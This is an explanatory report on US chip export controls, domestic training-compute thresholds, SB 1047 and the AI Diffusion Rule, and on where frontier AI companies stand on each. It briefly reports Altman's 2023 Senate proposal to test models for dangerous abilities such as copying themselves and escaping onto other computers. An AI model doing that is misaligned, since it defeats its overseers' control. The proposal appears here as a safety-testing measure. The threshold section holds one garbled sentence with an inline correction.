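# Frontier AI developers on chip export controls and domestic compute rules

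## Chip export controls, domestic compute rules and the companies they affect

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. For much of that time, Congress, the White House and several state legislatures have also debated rules for American companies that train the largest AI models, and adopted a few. Both policies work through computing power, or compute. In 2025, several leading American AI companies asked the federal government for tight controls on chip exports to China and, often in the same document, for relief from domestic training rules or a federal override of state AI laws.

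The industry never agreed on chip export controls or domestic compute rules. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, fought export controls that OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) supported. Positions also changed. In 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal rule with a training-compute threshold, and OpenAI asked for mandatory federal rules.

### Why governments regulate compute

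Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute, and only compute depends on scarce physical equipment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases the case for regulating compute on four properties. First, large data centres are hard to hide, since a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts. Second, a chip's owner can cut off a user, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm (the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s). Third, chips have rated speeds, so a regulator can add up their computing capacity. Fourth, the supply chain depends on very few firms. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the logic wafers for the leading American designs, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make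 the high-speed memory.

A satellite image can show a data centre but not what the chips inside are computing, so domestic rules have to rely on the owner or the developer to report that information.

Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, so their real access is larger, though probably still much smaller than that of the five American companies.

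### Training compute and thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten.

A simple estimate gets close to the true number. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it stores what it has learned in parameters, which are adjustable numbers. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a pass through the model costs about two operations per parameter. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, the figure that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derived. With N parameters and D tokens, the training compute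 C is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta's Llama 3.1 is a convenient example, since Meta published the inputs needed to estimate its training compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total Meta reports.

Meta ran the training on up to 16,384 H100s, each sustaining about 400 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the full cluster needs about 67 days, 500 chips would need about six years, and a single chip would need about 3,000 years. Chip controls could therefore slow a foreign developer, because a small stock of chips can do plenty of useful work but cannot train a model of this size in a practical amount of time.

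A training-run threshold is the amount of training compute above which a developer has a legal duty. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, set one at 10^26 FLOP. Llama 3.1's training compute was above the EU threshold but below the US one. The cluster that trained it would have had to run for almost six months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

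A compute threshold is attractive because developers can estimate roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and because most of the industry never comes near the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this argument for 10^26, reasoning that only a few companies can train at the frontier and that each does so only once or twice a year.

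That argument weakens with time if the number stays fixed. No publicly known model met the 10^26 threshold when the order came out, so the duty would not have applied to any model that an objecting company had released. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data to pass the threshold. Its median projection is about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 range runs from 61 to 528, depending on investment and on how many companies keep up, but even at the low end the rule would cover more than a handful of firms.

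There are other technical objections, and some of them seem to me-too companies and giants alike.

*Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is garbled and should be deleted. The text continues here.*

Another objection to compute thresholds is that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing regimes rely on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that these regimes all ignore inference, the compute a model uses when it answers. This matters because running a smaller model many times and picking the best answer can match the performance of a larger one. A company can oppose compute thresholds for these reasons and still want regulation.

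### Outward controls and domestic duties

The United States denies compute to foreign buyers mainly through export licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, lists the controlled items and decides which destinations require a licence. A separate review policy sets out how BIS will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial", an exporter can apply but should expect a refusal; the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that some lawyers regard this as effectively a ban. Applications reviewed case by case have a real chance of approval.

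The Bureau of Industry and Security can open or close a market through its license review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips. It did so in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The conditions include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at 50% of the product's US volume, and checks on who uses the chips remotely.

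Two other controls on foreign access to chips reach further than a ban on shipments to one country. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted the world into three tiers for licensing. The tiers mattered to anyone planning data centres abroad. The second control is a limit on remote access, since a Chinese company can rent chips in another country without importing any. The Remote Access Security Act, one of the bills in Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), addresses this practice.

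Domestic compute rules put duties on developers or data centres inside the United States. The lightest rules require only reporting. Biden's order, for example, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of safety tests. Stricter rules can require testing, make developers liable for failing to take care, or require a licence before a large run starts. Critics of licensing warned early on of regulatory capture, where rules end up protecting large incumbents from smaller rivals.

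Outward and domestic policy overlap somewhat. Biden's order also imposed a duty on American cloud companies whose foreign customers trained very large models, to close a gap in the chip controls.

### What BIS, Congress and the states can do

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, take public comments and wait before the final version takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its power, exempts it from those steps, so it can act quickly. The January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. BIS can still invite comments, and the White House can ask for views without proposing a rule, as it did in early 2025 for its AI Action Plan. The replies are useful evidence because companies put specific requests in writing.

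Congress delegated the power to control exports and can narrow or revoke it. One House bill would require Congress to approve certain chip licences by joint resolution. Sponsors often try to attach such measures to the defence policy bill, the NDAA, because Congress passes it every year. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the NDAA.

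Congress can also create domestic duties that outlast a presidency. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Most such bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a domestic statute is much harder for a company to get than a BIS rule.

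States have no comparable role in chip exports because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce. But they can regulate developers that do business within their borders, and California and New York have passed laws aimed at frontier developers.

Federal preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, with or without federal rules to replace them. The Center for American Progress (2025), an advocacy group critical of these proposals, distinguishes replacing state law from a moratorium, which pauses state authority for a time and need not set a federal standard. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a House framework with a time limit. An executive order is weaker than either approach. The one President Trump signed in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge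 state AI laws in court, as Loyola University Chicago's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* explains, but it offered no comprehensive federal alternative.

### What the companies buy and sell

Export controls take customers away from chip vendors such as Nvidia and AMD, and can help their competitors. In China, for example, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power during 2025, after official Nvidia exports paused. Rules that apply to training runs above a set threshold impose no direct duty on chip vendors.

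Cloud providers buy chips and rent out access to them. Country caps restrict where they can build, and remote-access rules restrict whom they can serve. They may also benefit, because chips that do not go to China can go to American buyers. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that Chinese sales will not delay American orders.

Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models and sell access to them. They need chips and compete with Chinese developers, many of which release open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Chip export controls burden those competitors, but frontier developers themselves bear the burden of a domestic compute threshold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, about a hundred times the cluster that trained Llama 3.1, and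 Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.2 million. Both companies rented nearly all of this compute.

| Company | Main relevant business | Where its chips or compute come from |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Designs and sells AI chips | Outside manufacturers, chiefly TSMC |
| Google | Cloud, Gemini models, its own TPU chips | Mostly its own TPUs |
| Amazon | Cloud, its own Trainium chips | Mostly Nvidia |
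| Microsoft | Cloud | Mostly Nvidia |
| Meta | Trains models for its own products | Mostly Nvidia, with some rented capacity |
| OpenAI | Sells access to models | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | Sells access to models | Rents, mainly from Google and Amazon |

Google designs chips, rents them out and trains frontier models. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026. Amazon designs chips and runs a cloud business that supplies Anthropic. Microsoft supplies OpenAI and develops its own AI products. A single export rule can hurt one division of these companies and help another, so it is harder to predict their positions from their businesses than it is to predict Nvidia's.

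### The asymmetry

A company's position is asymmetric if it supports denying compute to foreign rivals and, at about the same time, opposes compute-based duties at home. Nvidia does not meet this definition, whatever it thinks of domestic rules, because it opposes chip controls. A developer also falls outside the definition if it supports a compute threshold that would bind its own training runs, or if it has taken no position on domestic rules.

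A developer can consistently support chip export controls and oppose domestic compute rules, because refusing chips to a foreign military and making an American company file a safety report are different acts with different purposes. Commercial interest, beliefs about security or political convenience could each lead a developer to hold both positions.

Companies that oppose domestic compute rules may object to different things. Suppose a bill in Congress required companies to report every training run above 10^26 FLOP. A company against all domestic AI rules would oppose the bill. A company that objects only to compute as the trigger might accept the same requirement if it depended on a test for dangerous capabilities. A company that objects only to state rules could support the bill as written, and might prefer it to fifty state versions.

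Requests for preemption are the hardest to classify. A company that asks Congress to replace a state threshold with a federal one has not opposed compute-based duties. But removing the state threshold without replacing it would end the duty, even if the company requesting this says it objects only to a patchwork of state laws.

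## Training-run thresholds in 2023 and 2024: from licensing proposals to the fight over SB 1047

In May 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft called for federal licensing of the most capable AI models, a stricter rule than any California or New York has since enacted. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that set a compute threshold but did not require a licence.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

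Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a licence, and Altman said the company had been calling for that. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Outside experts would audit the results.

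Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems such a law should cover. Altman replied that an amount of compute would be the easiest line to draw, though he was not sure it was the best one, and that the threshold would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted lighter treatment for startups, researchers and open-source developers. GeekWire (2023) reported that he thought oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

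The proposal drew criticism at the same hearing. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, saw no need for a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with stricter ones for riskier uses. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* said the licensing idea wasn't ready. Licensing also raised a worry about regulatory capture. Altman's exemption for small developers partly addresses this, but a startup that caught up with OpenAI would still have had to satisfy the agency. The proposal would also have put little burden on OpenAI at the time. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for much more powerful future systems and that the models of 2023 did not need it.

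Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and cloud provider, endorsed the idea nine days later in *Governing AI* (2023). Its more detailed version of the licence would require advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments, testing by internal and external experts before release, and monitoring afterwards. Much like Altman, Microsoft saw training compute as a workable but imperfect proxy for capability, one that better algorithms would soon undermine. It suggested starting with a compute threshold for licensing and replacing it with a capability threshold "in short order".

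Microsoft also wanted the government to license the data centres where developers test or deploy these models. Operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity and physical security, and possibly show that they complied with export controls. They might also have to report any customer whose computing looked like a large training run. Microsoft was volunteering for domestic duties and offering to help enforce export controls, which is close to the opposite of the asymmetry. The proposal could also be read as self-interested, because an established cloud company can meet such standards more easily than a new one. However, Microsoft said developers should be able to choose among several licensed vendors and to build their own facilities.

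Congress did not create the agency. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in September 2023 that paired domestic licensing with export controls on AI models and hardware, but it never became law. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed much of the framework in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, again asking for "safety brakes" on AI that runs critical infrastructure and a requirement that developers know their customers and their cloud provider.

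### The federal reporting rule

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 adopted only the mildest part of these proposals, a duty to report. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. BIS began with a one-off mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register.

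A company would have come under the rule through either a training run of more than 10^26 operations or a computing cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. At the 16-bit precision common in training, that maximum corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s, about six times the cluster that trained Llama 3.1. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days at its theoretical maximum, or in about a month at a more realistic 40% of it. The cluster threshold would therefore have covered anyone able to reach the training threshold quickly, including a cloud provider that trained no models itself.

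A covered company would notify BIS every quarter of any covered activity it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions about security, ownership of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of safety tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The rule gave BIS no power to stop a training run. BIS expected it to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them large.

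OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon do not appear to have publicised their own comments on the proposal, so the clearest evidence of what the industry wanted comes from trade groups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked that reports be due once or twice a year and that companies have 60 days to answer questions. In its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), it also asked for a more secure way to file than email, an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests, and a list of activities that would not count as training. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted reports to be due only once a year.

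Much of the complaint was about paperwork. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours a year across all the companies. The trade groups divided this by 15, got 333 hours each, and called the figure far too low. The Chamber described 333 hours as the most BIS expected any company to need, which is backwards, because if only five companies shared the 5,000 hours, each would need 1,000. The Chamber said, plausibly, that a report would require work from the teams that run data centres, train models, test them for dangers and forecast customer demand, and then from the lawyers. CCIA also fairly pointed out a drafting problem. BIS said in its introduction that a company with nothing new to report could simply say so, but the text of the regulation clearly offered that option only to companies with no covered activity.

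None of the three groups asked BIS to drop the 10^26 threshold. CCIA and the software association SIIA (2024) wanted a consistent method of counting operations, and both pointed to one from the Frontier Model Forum, a body the leading developers had set up. SIIA also wanted the questions to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development and more on whether it had the right safeguards. It said that external evaluators usually cannot judge whether a model is fit for release, whereas Altman had proposed in 2023 that outside experts decide whether a model met the safety standards.

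The think tanks disagreed more sharply. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) warned that reporting could harm open-source AI, and cited researcher Sara Hooker's work against compute thresholds. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed the rule and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, wanted broader reports, a confidential channel for workers and a registry of large collections of chips. MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) suggested extra reports after any significant, unexpected event between the regular ones.

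The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Two months later, President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the California legislature passed an amended version at the end of August. It applied to a model only if the training run used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

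The price of computing determined which of these conditions mattered more. At the 400 trillion operations per second that each of Meta's H100s sustained, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. That costs $139 million at $2 an hour, but less than $100 million once the price falls below about $1.44. As computing got cheaper, more developers would pass 10^26 operations without spending over $100 million. The cost condition therefore partly addressed the problem of a fixed compute threshold catching more companies every year.

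Before training a covered model, the bill required a developer to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The developer had to publish a redacted version of the plan and give the state's Attorney General access to the full text. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, undergo a yearly independent audit. Cloud providers had to check the identity of customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model.

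The Attorney General could sue. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that barely met the cost test, the first penalty would be at most about $10 million, plus any damages.

These duties overlap with what Altman and Microsoft had proposed: testing before release, outside audits, security standards and checks on cloud customers. But SB 1047 was weaker on the central point, because it did not require developers to get an agency's approval before training or releasing a model.

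### Where the companies stood

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August 2024 and signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because of its importance to American competitiveness and national security. He added that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. He also pointed out that companies could not avoid SB 1047 by leaving California, since it covered any company doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters.

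Google registered its position as "oppose unless amended". Meta registered "concerns", though its objections were stronger than that label. It told Wiener that the bill would endanger open-source models, depended on standards that did not yet exist and would fragment regulation. Trade groups for the large technology companies also opposed the bill.

In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. It wanted to remove most of the state's power to punish companies before any harm had occurred, and to drop a planned agency for frontier models. Under its alternative, companies would write their own safety plans, and a poor plan would count against a company in court if a catastrophe followed. The legislature adopted much of this in August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits likely outweighed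 its costs, adding "we are not certain of this". Anthropic never formally supported the bill, though many people read the letter as an endorsement.

Elon Musk gave SB 1047 lukewarm support, calling it a tough call and saying California should probably pass the bill. His company xAI would not have been exempt, since its Grok-3 passed 10^26 operations six months later. But Musk was also suing OpenAI at the time, so it is hard to treat his support as a clear case of a developer acting against its own interest. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies also signed a letter supporting the bill, including some from companies that were lobbying against it.

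### Is compute a good trigger?

The technical case against a compute threshold is that the compute used to train a model does not always indicate how dangerous it is. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model is trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match its performance with about 1.25 × 10^25, which is below a threshold set at 10^26. A narrow model trained on biological data can be dangerous at far lower levels of compute, which is why Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for such models.

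Another problem with thresholds is that the same model could fall above or below one depending on how its developer counts training operations. BIS proposed to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and to include the later stages of training, such as learning from human feedback.

Most supporters of compute thresholds accept all this, but point out that a regulator can only test what a model does once the model exists. Some of the duties in SB 1047, such as protecting the weights from theft, had to begin before training, when the developer knows the compute budget but not the result. Microsoft had also observed in 2023 that larger models sometimes show abilities that their developers did not predict and could not see in smaller ones. If that is right, the largest runs deserve a closer look because nobody yet knows what they will produce. The compute threshold then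 selects which models to test, and what happens next depends on the results.

SB 1047 mostly followed that design. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have had to find out whether it was dangerous, but the bill did not ban such models or presume that they were. It also let a state agency change the compute figure starting in 2027. The $100 million condition, which protected small companies, would have stayed in the statute, so the agency could not have extended the bill to cheaper models, however dangerous, by changing the compute figure.

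### Liability, state power and open-weight models

Anthropic objected to enforcement before harm because the science of AI safety was young and a state agency might lock in the wrong tests. Under the bill's earlier text, the Attorney General could have sought penalties over a company's safety practices even if nothing had gone wrong. The August amendments largely removed that power, though Amodei noted in his letter that traces of it remained in the audit requirement and in the state's ability to seek court orders. Those who wanted stronger enforcement could reasonably reply that a company that contributes to a disaster may not be able to pay for it, so the threat of a later lawsuit may deter too little. On the timing of enforcement, the final bill was much closer to what the companies had asked for than to Altman's proposed licensing agency, which would have acted entirely before any harm.

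OpenAI's argument about state action is harder to test against the bill's text, because it would apply to almost any state law on frontier models. The argument has some merit, since weapons and cyberattacks are federal concerns and the federal government has classified information that the California Attorney General lacks. Wiener agreed that Congress would be the better place for such a law, but Congress had not passed one, and it could override California's law if it did. The Senate bills OpenAI had endorsed that summer would have given the federal AI Safety Institute a basis in statute and funded research and education, but none would have required developers to test models before releasing them. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained publicly that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, then opposed it once there was an actual bill.

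That charge is slightly overstated, since a company can sincerely want one federal rule and no state rules. But it would be weaker if OpenAI had spent 2024 pressing for a binding federal substitute. When Altman next testified in the Senate, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered rules should not slow down American AI (Fortune, 2025).

Meta had the most specific objection, because it released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, and a developer cannot shut down a copy running on someone else's computer. The final bill therefore limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. It also made a company that modified an existing covered model responsible for the result if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Few startups would have come close to using that much compute, which is most of what it took to train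 Llama 3.1.

Below that level, though, the original developer remained responsible for modified versions and had to take reasonable care that they would not cause critical harm. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model can take very little compute, so Meta was right that the bill put a heavier burden on open-weight releases than on models kept on a company's own servers. Supporters could answer that this reflected a real difference in risk, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. The bill also required only reasonable care, so an open-weight developer would not automatically be liable for everything strangers did with its model. No one can know how much caution a court would have required before a release.

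### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, mainly because of its size threshold. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was working in a high-risk setting or making critical decisions. IBM had made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023.

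The $100 million condition did create the gap described in the first point. That gap is weaker as a reason for a veto, because danger from small models is an argument for covering them too, and the veto meant that the bill's duties did not apply to large models either. The second point is a real disagreement about what to regulate. Rules for particular uses work well for a bank that uses AI in lending, but they do much less about a model that helps someone build a weapon, because that person will not register the use.

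Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He rejected the view that California has no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

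## The AI Diffusion Rule: how developers, cloud providers and chip makers responded

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. Earlier controls had centred on China and a limited list of other countries. The rule also limited how many chips friendly countries such as Poland and India could buy, and how much of their computing power American cloud companies could keep abroad. The think tank CSIS suggested in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the rule might be the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history.

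An American company that sells nothing to China can support keeping chips from China at little cost to itself. But the AI Diffusion Rule restricted sales and construction in more than a hundred countries where American companies did business or hoped to, so supporting it could be expensive, more so for some companies than others.

### How the rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided the world into three groups, which the companies called tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies there could buy chips without a licence if they certified, among other things, that they would not resell the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a very large model. The bottom tier was China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, other countries under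 an American arms embargo, and Macau. The rule left the strict controls on them unchanged. All other countries were in the middle tier.

A company's tier depended on its headquarters as well as its location, so the rule treated a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany like a Chinese company. BIS cited reports that Chinese firms had been buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries with no controls.

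For the middle tier, BIS measured chips in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP each calendar year without a licence. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts that at roughly 1,700 advanced chips and says the overwhelming majority of orders were smaller.

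Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a national cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 chips, for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap and refuse applications after that. A government that agreed to protect the chips and align its export controls with American ones could get its cap doubled.

Data-centre operators could escape the national caps by becoming "validated end users", which meant meeting strict security standards. There were two versions of this status:

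- A company with its headquarters in the top tier could apply for universal status and then build almost anywhere outside the bottom tier. It could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the top-tier countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.
- A company from the middle tier could apply for national status, which came with its own allowance in each country where it operated. The allowance grew from the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these figures to stay about a year behind the clusters it expected frontier training to need.

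According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips bought under either status would not count against the host country's cap. The cap of 50,000 therefore mattered much less to Microsoft or Google than the percentages did. A company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could put 70,000 in Poland, which is more than Poland's cap, and 250,000 across the middle tier.

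BIS also required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporters could expect a refusal for countries outside the top tier. But a company based in the top tier could hold such weights in any country outside the bottom tier if it met security conditions, so American developers could still run their models from American-owned data centres in Singapore, for example. The rule put no new limits on access to models through apps or programming interfaces.

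The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, because somebody who wanted to misuse it could download the open model instead. The effective threshold for controls would therefore have risen as open models improved.

The 10^26 threshold matched the one in Biden's reporting order, but the duty applied only when weights left the country. A developer could train and release a model in the United States without permission. The closest thing to a domestic duty applied to cloud providers. If a company from a country outside the top tier used an American cloud to train a model above the threshold, even through an American subsidiary, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

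### How much training the chip limits allowed

The chip limits and the 10^26 threshold use different units but are easy to convert. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing the legal limits by that number gives the 1,700 and 50,000 chips in the White House's summary.

In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of their maximum speed. That is about 396 trillion operations per second, very close to what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1. The time for a run of 10^26 operations is then

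time = 10^26 ÷ (number of chips × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4)

| Limit | H100 equivalents | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly exemption for one buyer | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| National cap | 50,000 | 2 months |
| National cap with a government agreement | 100,000 | 1 month |
| Middle-tier trusted operator, per country, in 2027 | 320,000 | 9 days |

The exemption looks safe on these figures, since no developer wants to wait almost five years for a model. Even with the exemption renewing every calendar year, a buyer who took the full amount each January and kept every chip running would need about two years and seven months to reach 10^26 operations, which is still far too slow to compete at the frontier.

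Under the national cap, a country that put all 50,000 chips into one cluster could train a model using 10^26 operations in two months, although hospitals, banks and universities would want some of the chips too. BIS did not claim that the cap would prevent this. It wanted these countries to be able to develop models short of the frontier, which it expected to keep advancing. A run of 10^27 operations would take the same cluster about 19 months.

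### Nvidia and the cloud providers

The companies' exposure to the rule varied a great deal, and their public positions mostly followed it.

| Company | What the rule affected | Position in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip sales to the middle tier | Opposed the rule |
| Oracle | Cloud data centres around the world | Wanted BIS to withdraw it and start again |
| Microsoft | Cloud data centres, many in middle-tier countries | Wanted to keep the security standards and drop the caps |
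| Google | Cloud data centres, including its own TPU chips | Objected to the burden on American cloud providers |
| Amazon | Cloud data centres, including its own Trainium chips | None apparent |
| OpenAI | Access to chips, and growth abroad | Wanted more countries in the top tier |
| Anthropic | Access to chips | Strongly supported the rule and wanted parts of it tightened |

Nvidia had the most to lose. It had over 80% of the market for graphics processing units, the chips behind most AI (Fortune, 2025), and it earned more abroad than in the United States. China accounted for 17% of its revenue (Fortune, 2025), but the rule barely changed what Nvidia could sell there. The new threat was to its sales in the middle tier.

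Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and a "sweeping overreach". In Nvidia's statement, he argued that it would do nothing for American security, partly because it would control technology already common in gaming PCs. That was a poor example, because BIS had let exporters send chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres to any country outside the bottom tier without a licence.

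Finkle also complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret. The White House said officials had spent ten months talking to companies, members of Congress and allies. Both accounts could be true, because officials can meet a company many times without showing it a draft. BIS invited comments only after it had issued the rule, with compliance due to begin on 15 May.

Oracle was even more hostile. Its executive vice president, Ken Glueck, attacked a draft before BIS had published anything. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Glueck (2024) called the plan the worst technology idea any government had ever had, worse than the Clipper Chip, a notorious 1990s scheme to give the government access to encrypted calls.

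In his more substantive later posts, he argued that AI chips had become an ordinary part of cloud computing. Most of them, he wrote, ran things like fraud detection or hospital systems in data centres that Oracle and its competitors controlled, so a customer could not carry them off to build a supercomputer. He added that the few sites large enough to train frontier models used too much power to hide. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) agreed that the government should control frontier training abroad, but wanted it to identify those sites and regulate only them. He dismissed the exemption for small orders as almost meaningless for a cloud company. This is consistent with the White House's point about how many orders the exemption covered, because universities buy far fewer chips than cloud providers.

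He still objected to the final rule, and his best argument was against its percentages. If Oracle installed more chips in the United States to run video games, its total would grow and it could put more chips in India. But whether a given number of chips in India is dangerous doesn't depend on what Oracle does at home. This seems right if security is the only aim. The White House also wanted to keep frontier training in the United States, and a ratio makes sense for that.

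Glueck (2025), in *America Last*, also divided the 25% total limit by the 7% limit per country, got about 3.6, and concluded that the rule effectively shrank 143 middle-tier countries to three and a half. That follows only if a company puts the maximum in each country, since one that put 1% of its computing power in each could serve 25. Glueck's complaint about security costs was stronger. The standards came from a programme for the American government's own data, and he said that no data centre outside American jurisdiction could currently meet them, because one standard required data centres to be within that jurisdiction. He asked BIS to withdraw the rule, publish a new proposal and consult the industry. He did not oppose controls on China and said that American industry would accept stricter ones.

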